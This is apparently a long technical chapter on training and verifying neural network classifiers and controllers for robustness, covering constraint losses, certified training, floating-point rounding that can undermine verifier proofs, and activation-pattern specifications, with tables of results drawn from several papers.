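The criterion covers every input within ε of x, so training should use the input with the highest loss. Finding that input exactly is as hard as verification, and training would have to do it again for every image each time the weights change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds an approximate answer by repeating the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

1. Start from a random point within ε of x.
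2. Calculate how the output change responds to each input value, and move every value by one step in the direction that increases the change.
3. If the point is now outside the allowed region, replace it with the nearest point inside. For images, this also keeps every pixel between black and white.
4. Repeat, and keep the worst point found.

In the example, start from (1.1, 0.6) with a step of 0.15. Raising either input raises the first score, which has moved the most, so the next point is (1.25, 0.75), where that score has changed by 0.5. Another step leads to (1.4, 0.9), which is outside the square, so PGD moves back to (1.3, 0.8). The change there is 0.6, the largest possible in the square. (The search follows the output change and not the loss, because the loss is 0 all around the starting point and so gives no direction.)

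In a large network, PGD can get stuck at a point that is not the worst one, so Flinkow and colleagues used 30 random restarts with 20 steps each in the MNIST experiment. Even so, a constraint loss of 0 means only that PGD found no violation, and they acknowledge that loss-based methods provide almost no formal guarantees.

### Weighting the two losses

The network still has to classify correctly, so training minimises a weighted sum:

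total loss = α × prediction loss + β × constraint loss

Casadio and colleagues use α = 1 and β = 0.2. Flinkow and colleagues use GradNorm, an algorithm that adjusts the balance during training.

The small network gives class 1 a probability of 0.73 at (1, 0.5), so the cross-entropy is 0.31 if class 1 is the correct label. The constraint loss at the worst point is 0.2. Casadio and colleagues weight the cross-entropy by 1 and the constraint loss by 0.2, which gives a total loss of 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.35.

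The loss weights matter because a network can meet the criterion just by shrinking its scores, which changes none of its predictions. Multiplying both scores of the small network by 2/3 reduces the largest change from 0.6 to 0.4, which brings the constraint loss to 0, but the cross-entropy rises to 0.41 because the network is less confident. This raises the total loss from 0.35 to 0.41 when β = 0.2 but lowers it from 0.51 to 0.41 when β = 1, so training favors this shrinking only at the larger β.

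Casadio and colleagues also argue that the constraint loss should compare the output at x′ with the network's own output at x. Some earlier constraints compare it with the true label instead, which penalises a network that is stable but wrong. Both losses then measure accuracy, so their weights no longer control the balance between accuracy and robustness.

Flinkow and colleagues' results on MNIST show how much training for the criterion can help. They compared DL2 with fuzzy logic, which gives each formula a truth value between 0 and 1 instead of a cost:

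| Training | Criterion met, attack | Criterion met, random changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.49% | 85.64% | 99.30% |
| DL2 | 92.38% | 98.08% | 96.96% |
| Fuzzy logic | 92.18% | 99.15% | 86.27% |

DL2 lowered accuracy by about 2 points and fuzzy logic lowered it by 13, but their results under attack were almost the same. The attack may have missed some violations, so the networks may satisfy the criterion less often than measured.

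### Verifying the trained networks

Casadio and colleagues did use a verifier, Marabou. They worked with Fashion-MNIST, which contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, and a version of the GTSRB traffic sign dataset reduced to ten classes and 48 × 48 greyscale images. For each dataset they trained four networks, each with one hidden layer of 30 ReLUs. They chose this size so that Marabou could handle the networks.

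The baseline network learned from cross-entropy alone. The other three also had a constraint loss, for strong classification robustness (with a threshold of 0.52), for the epsilon-delta criterion or for Lipschitz robustness. The constants were ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10, with L∞ distances. Marabou then checked each network on 200 test images. The table shows the percentage of images for which each property held:

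| Trained for | Criterion, Fashion-MNIST | Correct class kept, Fashion-MNIST | Criterion, GTSRB | Correct class kept, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only (baseline) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Strong classification robustness | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Epsilon-delta criterion | 65.8 | 2.0 | 24.0 | 3.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 100 | 34.0 | 97.0 | 4.5 |

(A share of 65.8% is not a whole number of images out of 200, and the paper does not explain it.)

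Training greatly affected how well networks satisfied the criterion and reduced accuracy only slightly. Casadio and colleagues used versions with 100 hidden ReLUs for testing with attacks. With these four kinds of training, those versions had accuracies of 86.6% to 88.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 91.9% to 93.3% on GTSRB.

Casadio and colleagues conclude that it is best to train for a stronger property than the one to be verified. Their results support this, but the Lipschitz property was stronger partly because of the constants chosen: its target implies δ = 1, while Marabou checked only δ = 10. If PGD finds a point at the edge of the region where a score has changed by 6, the Lipschitz loss is 5, but the loss for the criterion with δ = 10 is already 0. Training for the criterion therefore stops reducing the change in score once PGD's worst point is at the limit, and any slightly worse point that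 PGD missed is a violation. Training for the criterion with δ = 1 and verifying it with δ = 10 would leave the same margin as the Lipschitz training did. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the Lipschitz form itself.

The results in the columns for the correct class are much weaker. On Fashion-MNIST, the Lipschitz-trained network met the criterion for every image but kept the correct class for only 34%. By the 2δ rule, δ = 10 guarantees the class only if the margin is above 20. For each of the other images, the network must have either misclassified the original or had a margin of 20 or less. On GTSRB, at least 92.5% of the images met the criterion but did not keep the correct class. Meeting the criterion with a δ this loose guarantees very little about the network's decisions. Checking smaller values of δ against each image's margin would have been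 more informative.

The figures are also low partly because ε is large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps out of 255, while researchers usually test colour photographs with 2 or 8 steps.

None of the networks had Lipschitz robustness for any image, including those trained for it. Casadio and colleagues say in one place that the networks did not satisfy the property, and in another that verifying it is not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou. Real violations are quite likely, because a Fashion-MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a score with an average slope of 0.013 per pixel can change ten times as fast as the input.

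In the attack tests on the larger networks, adversarial training protected best against violations of the criterion, ahead of Lipschitz training. Adversarial training teaches the network to classify images altered by PGD correctly, without a separate constraint loss. It reduced accuracy on GTSRB from 92.4% to 83.5%. Casadio and colleagues did not include an adversarially trained network in the Marabou experiment, so it is unknown whether its robustness can be proved. Adding randomly altered images to the training data gave worse results than the baseline in the small networks, but it helped in a much larger 18-layer network. Random testing could not distinguish the networks, because the criterion held at 100% of the sampled points.

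### One specification for training and verification

An engineer who writes the loss function and the verifier's queries separately may train for one property and verify another. Vehicle is a specification language designed to prevent this. The engineer states the property once, and Vehicle's compiler translates it into both a loss function and queries for a verifier.

Vehicle's tutorial *Proving Neural Network Robustness* shows how this works for handwritten digits. The specification declares a network that takes a 28 × 28 image and returns ten scores. It requires that the correct digit score higher than all the others after any change of at most ε per pixel that leaves a valid image. The user supplies the network, the images, their labels and ε when running the tool. The tutorial sets ε to 0.005, just over one brightness step, and Marabou proves the property for both images supplied. Each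 proof takes nine queries, one for each wrong digit.

This example checks classification robustness. The epsilon-delta criterion is harder to check in this way because the network appears twice in its formula, as f(x′) and f(x), and Marabou allows only one occurrence per specification. For the local form, we can avoid the second occurrence by entering the scores at x as constants.

Using one specification helps only if it is translated correctly into a loss. Affeldt and colleagues studied this translation by defining DL2, several fuzzy logics and a logic called STL in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In the process they found and fixed errors in earlier papers and supplied missing parts of proofs.

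One property they examined is shadow-lifting, which means that improving either part of an "and" always improves the whole. If two constraints have losses of 5 and 3, DL2 adds them, so reducing either loss by 1 lowers the total from 8 to 7. Gödel logic, one of the fuzzy logics, counts only the part that is furthest from being true, so training gets no signal to improve the other part. A drawback of DL2 is that writing the same constraint twice doubles its loss. Affeldt and colleagues cite a proof that no logic can have shadow-lifting, ignore repetition and also give the same result however the parts are grouped.

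These translations are easy to get wrong. A table in Flinkow and colleagues' paper appears to swap DL2's rules for "and" and "or". If software followed that table, the loss for "A and B" would be 0 whenever A held, even if B failed badly. A machine-checked translation rules out such errors, but it doesn't guarantee that PGD finds the worst input or that the trained network has the property.

### Outputs with a physical meaning

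Choosing δ is easier when the output is a physical quantity. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network to steer a small robot car along a track made of Lego road plates. The network takes a 112 × 112-pixel greyscale image and outputs the coordinates of the centre of the track in that image. Here δ is a distance in the image, so an engineer can work out how many pixels of error the car can tolerate.

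One network was trained on 385 labelled images, and another on the same images with a constraint loss based on Gödel logic. The constraint loss made the second network satisfy the epsilon-delta criterion much more often in tests, but attempts to prove the criterion failed for both networks. The verifier α,β-CROWN would have needed modification to handle a network that doesn't classify. Of four other verifiers, one returned "unknown", one returned an error, and two did not support the network's operations.

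Another tool, NNV, did calculate output ranges for one image. At ε = 0.001, the range for the horizontal coordinate was 9 to 107 for the ordinary network and 8 to 107 for the other network. Ranges this wide cannot prove a δ below 49 pixels. Bukhari and colleagues take them as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the width may equally be due to NNV's loose approximations.

Kessler and colleagues trained one version of their glider's network on the decisions of a conventional controller. For another version, they added a penalty equal to the steepest slope that PGD found around the training points. Marabou accepts only one network, so they combined two copies into one that processes two inputs side by side.

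They report their results by L and ε. Converting these to the δ = L/ε that they actually checked gives the following shares of training points with a proof:

| ε | δ | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | timed out | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | timed out | 13.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | timed out | 0% |

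They also tested ten combinations with δ of 1 or more, and both networks scored 100% on all of them. If the output is scaled to run from 0 to 1, as the inputs are, these ten results are trivial, because no output could move further than that. The remaining results show a small benefit from robust training. (For the ordinary network, the share rises from 96.1% to 98.5% when ε increases and δ stays the same. That can't happen on a fixed set of points, so the two figures probably cover different points because of timeouts.)

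Kessler and colleagues also checked whether the controller always pitches the glider down when it is far enough above its target line. Marabou could prove this only for distances above 46 with ordinary training and above 30 with robust training. The horizontal positions in the data span about 41 in the same units, and Kessler and colleagues concede that thresholds this large are useless in practice.

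Flinkow and colleagues trained a larger controller for the same glider to be Lipschitz robust with L = 0.3. The ordinary controller failed the attack at every test point, while the one trained with DL2 passed at 72% of them and the one trained with fuzzy logic passed at 94%. However, the typical output error grew from 3% of the output's working range to 15% with DL2 and 18% with fuzzy logic. It is easy to make a controller robust if it hardly reacts to its inputs, but such a controller can't steer well.

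### Certified training

PGD can miss the worst input, so a loss based on it may be lower than the worst-case loss. Certified training instead uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss, usually computed by interval propagation.

For class invariance in the small network at ε = 0.3, the smallest gap between the scores is 0.4, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.51. The intervals allow a gap as low as −0.2, which gives an upper bound of 0.80 on the cross-entropy. Reducing this bound makes the network more robust and tightens the intervals, which makes later verification easier.

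The same approach would suit the epsilon-delta criterion. We could replace the output change that PGD finds with the largest change that the intervals allow. A constraint loss of 0 on a training image would then prove that the network satisfies the criterion for that image. Flinkow and colleagues suggest, as future work, combining certified training with losses from logical constraints. The results so far are for class invariance with the true label.

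Interval bounds are loose, and training on them alone makes networks much less accurate. Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds but worse networks, apparently because the resulting loss is harder to minimise. Recent methods therefore combine intervals with attacks. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the attack loss, and SABR computes intervals only for a small box around a point that PGD has found. These combined losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training.

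Melis and colleagues add a teacher network. Their method, AD-CERT, trains a student to give an attacked image the same probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives the original, and combines this with the interval loss. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) presents CC-Dist, which copies the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. Melis and colleagues compare the published results. Each cell gives the percentage of images with a proof, followed by ordinary accuracy in brackets:

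| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 56.0 (67.5) | 35.3 (48.5) | 19.8 (26.8) |
| CC-Dist | 64.6 (81.6) | 35.5 (55.1) | 27.9 (43.8) |
| AD-CERT | 65.1 (79.2) | 35.8 (53.7) | 28.2 (40.1) |
| SortNet | 56.9 (67.7) | 40.4 (54.8) | 18.2 (25.7) |

At small radii, the newer methods are far better than training with interval bounds alone. At 8/255, they raise the share of images proved robust by about half a percentage point, though they are more accurate on unaltered images. SortNet, whose design gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1, is well ahead at that radius, and the CC-Dist paper calls Lipschitz-based methods the clear leaders there.

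Differences of a few tenths of a point may reflect tuning more than the method. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings and teacher, it reached 59.8% at 2/255, almost 5 points below its published result. To study this problem, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, ran an automated search over the training settings of four methods, with 300 trials for each benchmark. They then compared the full range of trade-offs between accuracy and provable robustness each method could reach.

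Most published results came from poorly tuned methods. At 2/255, better settings improved SABR by more than a point on both measures and raised the ordinary accuracy of CROWN-IBP, an older method, by almost 6 points. By comparison, AD-CERT's average lead over earlier ReLU networks on the colour images is 0.37 points. At 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues found only marginal progress since interval training began.

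They also point out that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with images held out from the training set instead, every method did worse on the test images, so the published figures overstate how well these networks would do on new images.

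## When a proof does not carry over to the deployed classifier

A proof of either property applies to an idealised network and to an input and region chosen in advance. The deployed classifier rounds its calculations, its inputs may be changed in ways that fall outside the region, and it also receives inputs that nobody has verified.

### Rounding in the network and in the verifier

Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. In real arithmetic, the small network gives class 1 the higher score at every input less than 0.5 away from (1, 0.5). One such input is (1, 0.00000001), where the scores are 1 + 0.00000001 and 1 − 0.00000001. In the 32-bit network, both scores round to 1, so the classes tie.

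Such errors are easier to allow for in the epsilon-delta criterion than in class invariance, because δ can be increased to cover them. If rounding changes each score by at most e, a network that meets the criterion with δ in real arithmetic meets it with δ + 2e when deployed, since the score may be off by e at both x and x′. Around (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.2, this raises δ from 0.4 to about 0.4000001. Class invariance has no tolerance to increase, so it is guaranteed to hold after rounding only if the gap between the scores exceeds 2e throughout the region.

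Rounding can also make a verifier's results wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier tool that calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a network with very small weights. The tool certified every output for every ε, although the network's class changes at the input 0. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already shown that attackers could exploit rounding systematically. They searched for counterexamples to a complete verifier's robustness results, and built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

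### Networks that change with the hardware

A proof from a verifier that uses exact arithmetic may still not hold for the deployed network, because the network rounds and its result depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, evaluated from left to right, 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 gives 2, but 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural network computations, lists three sources of variation between deployed systems: the order of summation, software that merges several operations into one, and scheduling.

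Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums like this one to hide backdoors in a digit classifier. They added a "detector" neuron whose output depends on the precision or the order of the additions. In most settings the network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly. When the network ran in the setting the detector targeted, the detector switched the predictions and accuracy fell to 0.11%.

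Two of the five networks from Szász and colleagues respond to precision, one to 32-bit and one to 64-bit arithmetic. The other three respond to the order of addition. Szász and colleagues ran those three in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. On a GPU with PyTorch, one of the three, Order1, classified 98.11% of the images correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% one at a time.

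They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on the networks, using the first 100 MNIST test images. A verifier passed if it certified none of the images.

| Network | Where the backdoor opened | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | at the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

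All three configurations of β-CROWN, the method behind the competition winner α,β-CROWN, failed on Order2. Szász and colleagues consider the four passes lucky, since those tools may have used wider intervals or a different order of addition. Interval arithmetic with careful rounding encloses the exact result and the rounded result for the verifier's own order of addition, but not always the results for other orders. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't reliably produce the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

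These failure rates don't apply to ordinary networks, because the researchers designed the networks they tested to deceive verifiers. An attacker would need to control the weights and know something about the deployment. That could happen when a company downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to vet it. The Order3 result is more theoretical than the others, since none of the tested environments used an order that triggered its backdoor.

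Szász and colleagues expect that a practical solution will need strong assumptions about the deployment. If the system always adds in the same order, interval propagation is sound as long as it follows that order and uses the same precision and rounding rules. According to *TAO*, the tool FPRev can recover the order that a system uses, and special libraries can make results reproducible, but they run considerably slower and require considerable engineering work.

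### Adding a bound for rounding errors

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, avoids the need to know the order. A standard bound on the rounding error of a sum holds for every order of addition, so Murray adds such bounds to the Lipschitz check. For each rival class, the new condition is

margin > L × ε + E₁ + E₂

Here the margin is the lead over that rival in the scores the deployed network computes at x, and L is the Lipschitz constant of this lead in real arithmetic. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε of x. The proof needs both bounds because it goes from the rounded lead at x to the exact lead, uses L to compare the exact leads at x and x′, and then returns to the rounded lead at x′. A larger L could not replace these terms, since rounding can change the output by a fixed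 amount however close two inputs are.

Murray calculates the bounds layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the previous layer's error and adds new error that grows with the size of the values. The method also checks that no value becomes too large for the format.

Murray tested how much rounding matters by looking for false certificates from the formally verified certifier of 2025, which computes in exact fractions but assumes that the network does too. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates at L2 distances of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack found no image that refuted a certificate.

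Murray then added one million to each value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect from the output. These two changes almost cancel in real arithmetic, but they leave rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates at ε = 0.3 were now false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The check with rounding bounds rejected all of them.

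Rounding bounds reduce the share of test inputs that the method can certify:

| Dataset | ε (L2) | Real arithmetic | With rounding bounds | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 kinds of character | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |

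The last column replaces some worst-case estimates with measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network. CIFAR-10 loses the most because rounding errors grow with the size of the whole input, while L × ε depends only on the size of the change. CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as long as ε, compared with 35 times for EMNIST, whose network has the same architecture.

This handles unknown orders well, but so far it covers only fully connected networks, and the user must still know the number format. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the Python program that issues the certificates has no such proof.

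### Verifying the program

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, including every rounding step. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example of what this can reveal. In exact arithmetic, the function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a sigmoid, never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

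Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The required property holds in 450 of them and fails in 462. They tested eight general-purpose software verifiers, allowing each 15 minutes of processor time per program:

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
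| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the queries correctly and 3% wrongly. Most of the wrong answers reported a violation that didn't exist, but PeSCo's ten wrong answers were false proofs.

The tools solved an average of 42% of the queries about single layers, but fewer than 10% of those in each category of whole networks. One category uses networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1. In real arithmetic, half of its 108 properties follow directly from that constant. ESBMC solved only 16 of the 108, ten of them on the smallest networks, which have layers of four values.

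Some of the wrong answers came from functions such as the exponential, whose exact results depend on the C library. When Manino and colleagues supplied the code of one library, almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on programs that use such functions disappeared. The benchmark has also exposed faults in the verifiers. An earlier version of it revealed an error in ESBMC, whose wrong answers then fell from 295 to none. Progress since then has been uneven. ESBMC solved 231 programs in 2025, with ten wrong answers, and 114 in 2026, with none.

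Counterexamples for ordinary networks mostly still work when the networks are implemented in code. Manino and colleagues translated queries from the neural network verification competition into C, including 208 properties that competition tools had refuted. For 206 of them, at least one of the known counterexamples still worked.

### Counterexamples that people would accept

Even with exact arithmetic, the region a verifier checks may contain points with different true classes. If changing an image of a 0 by at most ε can make it look like a 6, a network that labels the changed image "6" is correct, but the verifier still reports a violation.

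Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks, at L∞ distances of 0.03 and 0.05, and on three CIFAR-10 networks at 0.03, using 1,000 random images from each dataset. They counted a counterexample as justified if the network's new answer was a reasonable label for the changed image.

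To avoid judging thousands of images by hand, they used other classifiers as judges, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label counted as reasonable if at least three of the nine, or four of the thirteen, chose it. By this standard, 190 of the 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of the 2,231 for CIFAR-10 (3.4%) were justified. (The rates in the paper, 6.9% and 1.95%, match only the first network at ε = 0.03 in each group.)

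On MNIST, when the distance increased from 0.03 to 0.05, the number of unjustified counterexamples rose from 1,254 to 1,876, while the number of justified ones rose only from 94 to 96. This suggests that many of the justified counterexamples come from digits that were already ambiguous, not from clear digits that turned into others.

Afzal and colleagues then examined all 695 counterexamples for one MNIST network themselves. They agreed that 35 of the 48 counterexamples the judges had accepted were justified, and found another 44 justified ones among the 647 the judges had rejected. That makes 79 justified counterexamples, or 11.4% (the paper gives 12.86%). The same check on a CIFAR-10 network found 35 among 615, or 5.7%. So the usual property produces some false alarms, but roughly nine out of ten counterexamples were real mistakes.

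Afzal and colleagues propose a weaker property that lets the network give any label the judges accept for the original image. For the same MNIST network, only 22 (3.2%) of the 682 remaining counterexamples were justified, and the number of images with a proof rose from 294 to 307 out of 993. The weaker property removes many false alarms, but it also lets the network switch between two accepted labels, which may not suit a machine that has to act on one of them.

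### Activation patterns instead of balls

A ball can also be too small. Goodfellow and Papernot note that researchers choose small balls because people agree that everything inside has the same class, while the true region is probably larger and less regular. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured the L∞ distance between every two MNIST images of the same digit. Every distance was more than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 verification competition. Balls of that size around the training images would therefore contain none of the correctly labelled test images.

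One proposal describes the region by an activation pattern, a list of ReLUs that must be active and a list that must be inactive. The pattern for the digit 1 comes from running the network on all the training images of a 1. A ReLU that is active for at least 99% of them goes on the first list, and one active for at most 1% goes on the second. (The 99% threshold is called δ, but it is unrelated to output changes.) The region is every input that follows the pattern, however far it is from any known image. This resembles a region η in a hidden layer, except that the pattern can span several layers.

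In the small network, every input that makes h1 active and h2 inactive has a positive y1 and a y2 of 0, so the network predicts class 1. This activation pattern covers an infinite area, including (1, 5) and (−3, 4). But it doesn't include (1, 0.5), where both ReLUs are active, and the pattern with both active contains points of both classes. A pattern can therefore cover a far larger region than a ball and still not establish the class of a particular input.

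The threshold determines how much a pattern covers. For the digit 1, Geng and colleagues counted these test images:

| Threshold | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Other images that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

Marabou proved that if an input follows the 99% pattern for the digit 1, the network classifies it as a 1. This one proof covers 84% of the test images of 1s. The pattern also fixes the states of many ReLUs, which leaves the solver fewer cases to search. Across all ten digits, 78% of the test images follow the 99% pattern for their own digit. Geng and colleagues also showed that no input can follow the patterns of two digits.

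They also combined patterns with balls. Seven MNIST images had known adversarial examples within a distance of 0.05. When they considered only inputs that follow the 99% pattern, they could prove robustness for six of the seven at ε = 0.3. This doesn't make the network more robust, since the adversarial examples still exist outside the pattern and an attacker can use them. The proof is useful if the system checks the pattern each time it classifies an image and treats images that don't follow it as unverified.

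Patterns also come from the network, so they can't be used to find what it has learned wrongly. At the 99% threshold, 24 test images follow the pattern of a digit other than their label. Some MNIST labels are doubtful, but a proof for a pattern would apply equally to a real mistake and a correct answer. The method worked less well on colour photographs. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.12, even a 90% threshold allowed proofs for only three of seven images, and ruled out only one wrong class for each of the three.

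### What a certified share says about new inputs

Researchers usually report the share of test images for which they have a proof. With rounding bounds, Murray's MNIST network was certified and correct on 95.17% of 10,000 images. If new images come from the same source, and nobody used the test images to tune the network, we can expect a similar share to pass, with a sampling error of about ±0.4 percentage points. Casadio and colleagues' experiment with Marabou used only 200 images, so its share of 34% has a sampling error of almost ±7 points.

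The certified share is therefore a statistical estimate, even though each certificate is a mathematical proof. We can't use it to determine whether the next image belongs to the 95% or the 5%. The existing proofs rarely cover a new image of a digit, because it will normally lie outside the balls around the old ones.

The estimate also fails if the distribution of inputs changes, as it can with a new camera or different weather. Goodfellow and Papernot note that statistical guarantees usually cover only inputs from the same distribution as the training data. An attacker can also choose the starting image, and will prefer one of the 5%.

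We can avoid relying on the estimate by certifying each input when it arrives. This is impractical with a solver that takes minutes per image, but Murray's certifier, which uses a global Lipschitz constant, takes a few milliseconds.

Certifying each image as it arrives works even if an attacker has already changed it. Suppose the system receives x′ and certifies that the class is constant within ε of it. If the attacker moved the original image by at most ε, the original is also in that region, so the network would have given it the same class. The system can send uncertified images to a person, and the certified share predicts how many there will be. For Murray's networks, a person would review 4.5% of MNIST images but 81% of CIFAR-10 images, or 67% with the extra measurements.

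A certified prediction can be wrong. On the HIGGS data, the method certified 76.76% of the test inputs, but only 59.13% were both certified and correctly classified, so almost a quarter of the certified predictions were wrong.

Global properties extend stability to unseen inputs, but they don't show that the predictions there are correct. The gap between the small network's scores has a Lipschitz constant of 2 everywhere. At the input (100, 50) the margin is 100, which certifies class 1 for every distance below 50. If all the training inputs had coordinates between 0 and 2, we would have no reason to trust the prediction at (100, 50), yet its certified radius is a hundred times larger than the one at (1, 0.5). The confidence-based global property of Athavale and colleagues has the same limitation, since a network can be confident about inputs unlike any it was trained on.

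Goodfellow and Papernot conclude that verification must start by defining the set of inputs that the classifier should get right, which is often much larger than the test set. Engineers can define this set for an aircraft controller with five inputs by giving each input a range, but not for a photograph classifier.
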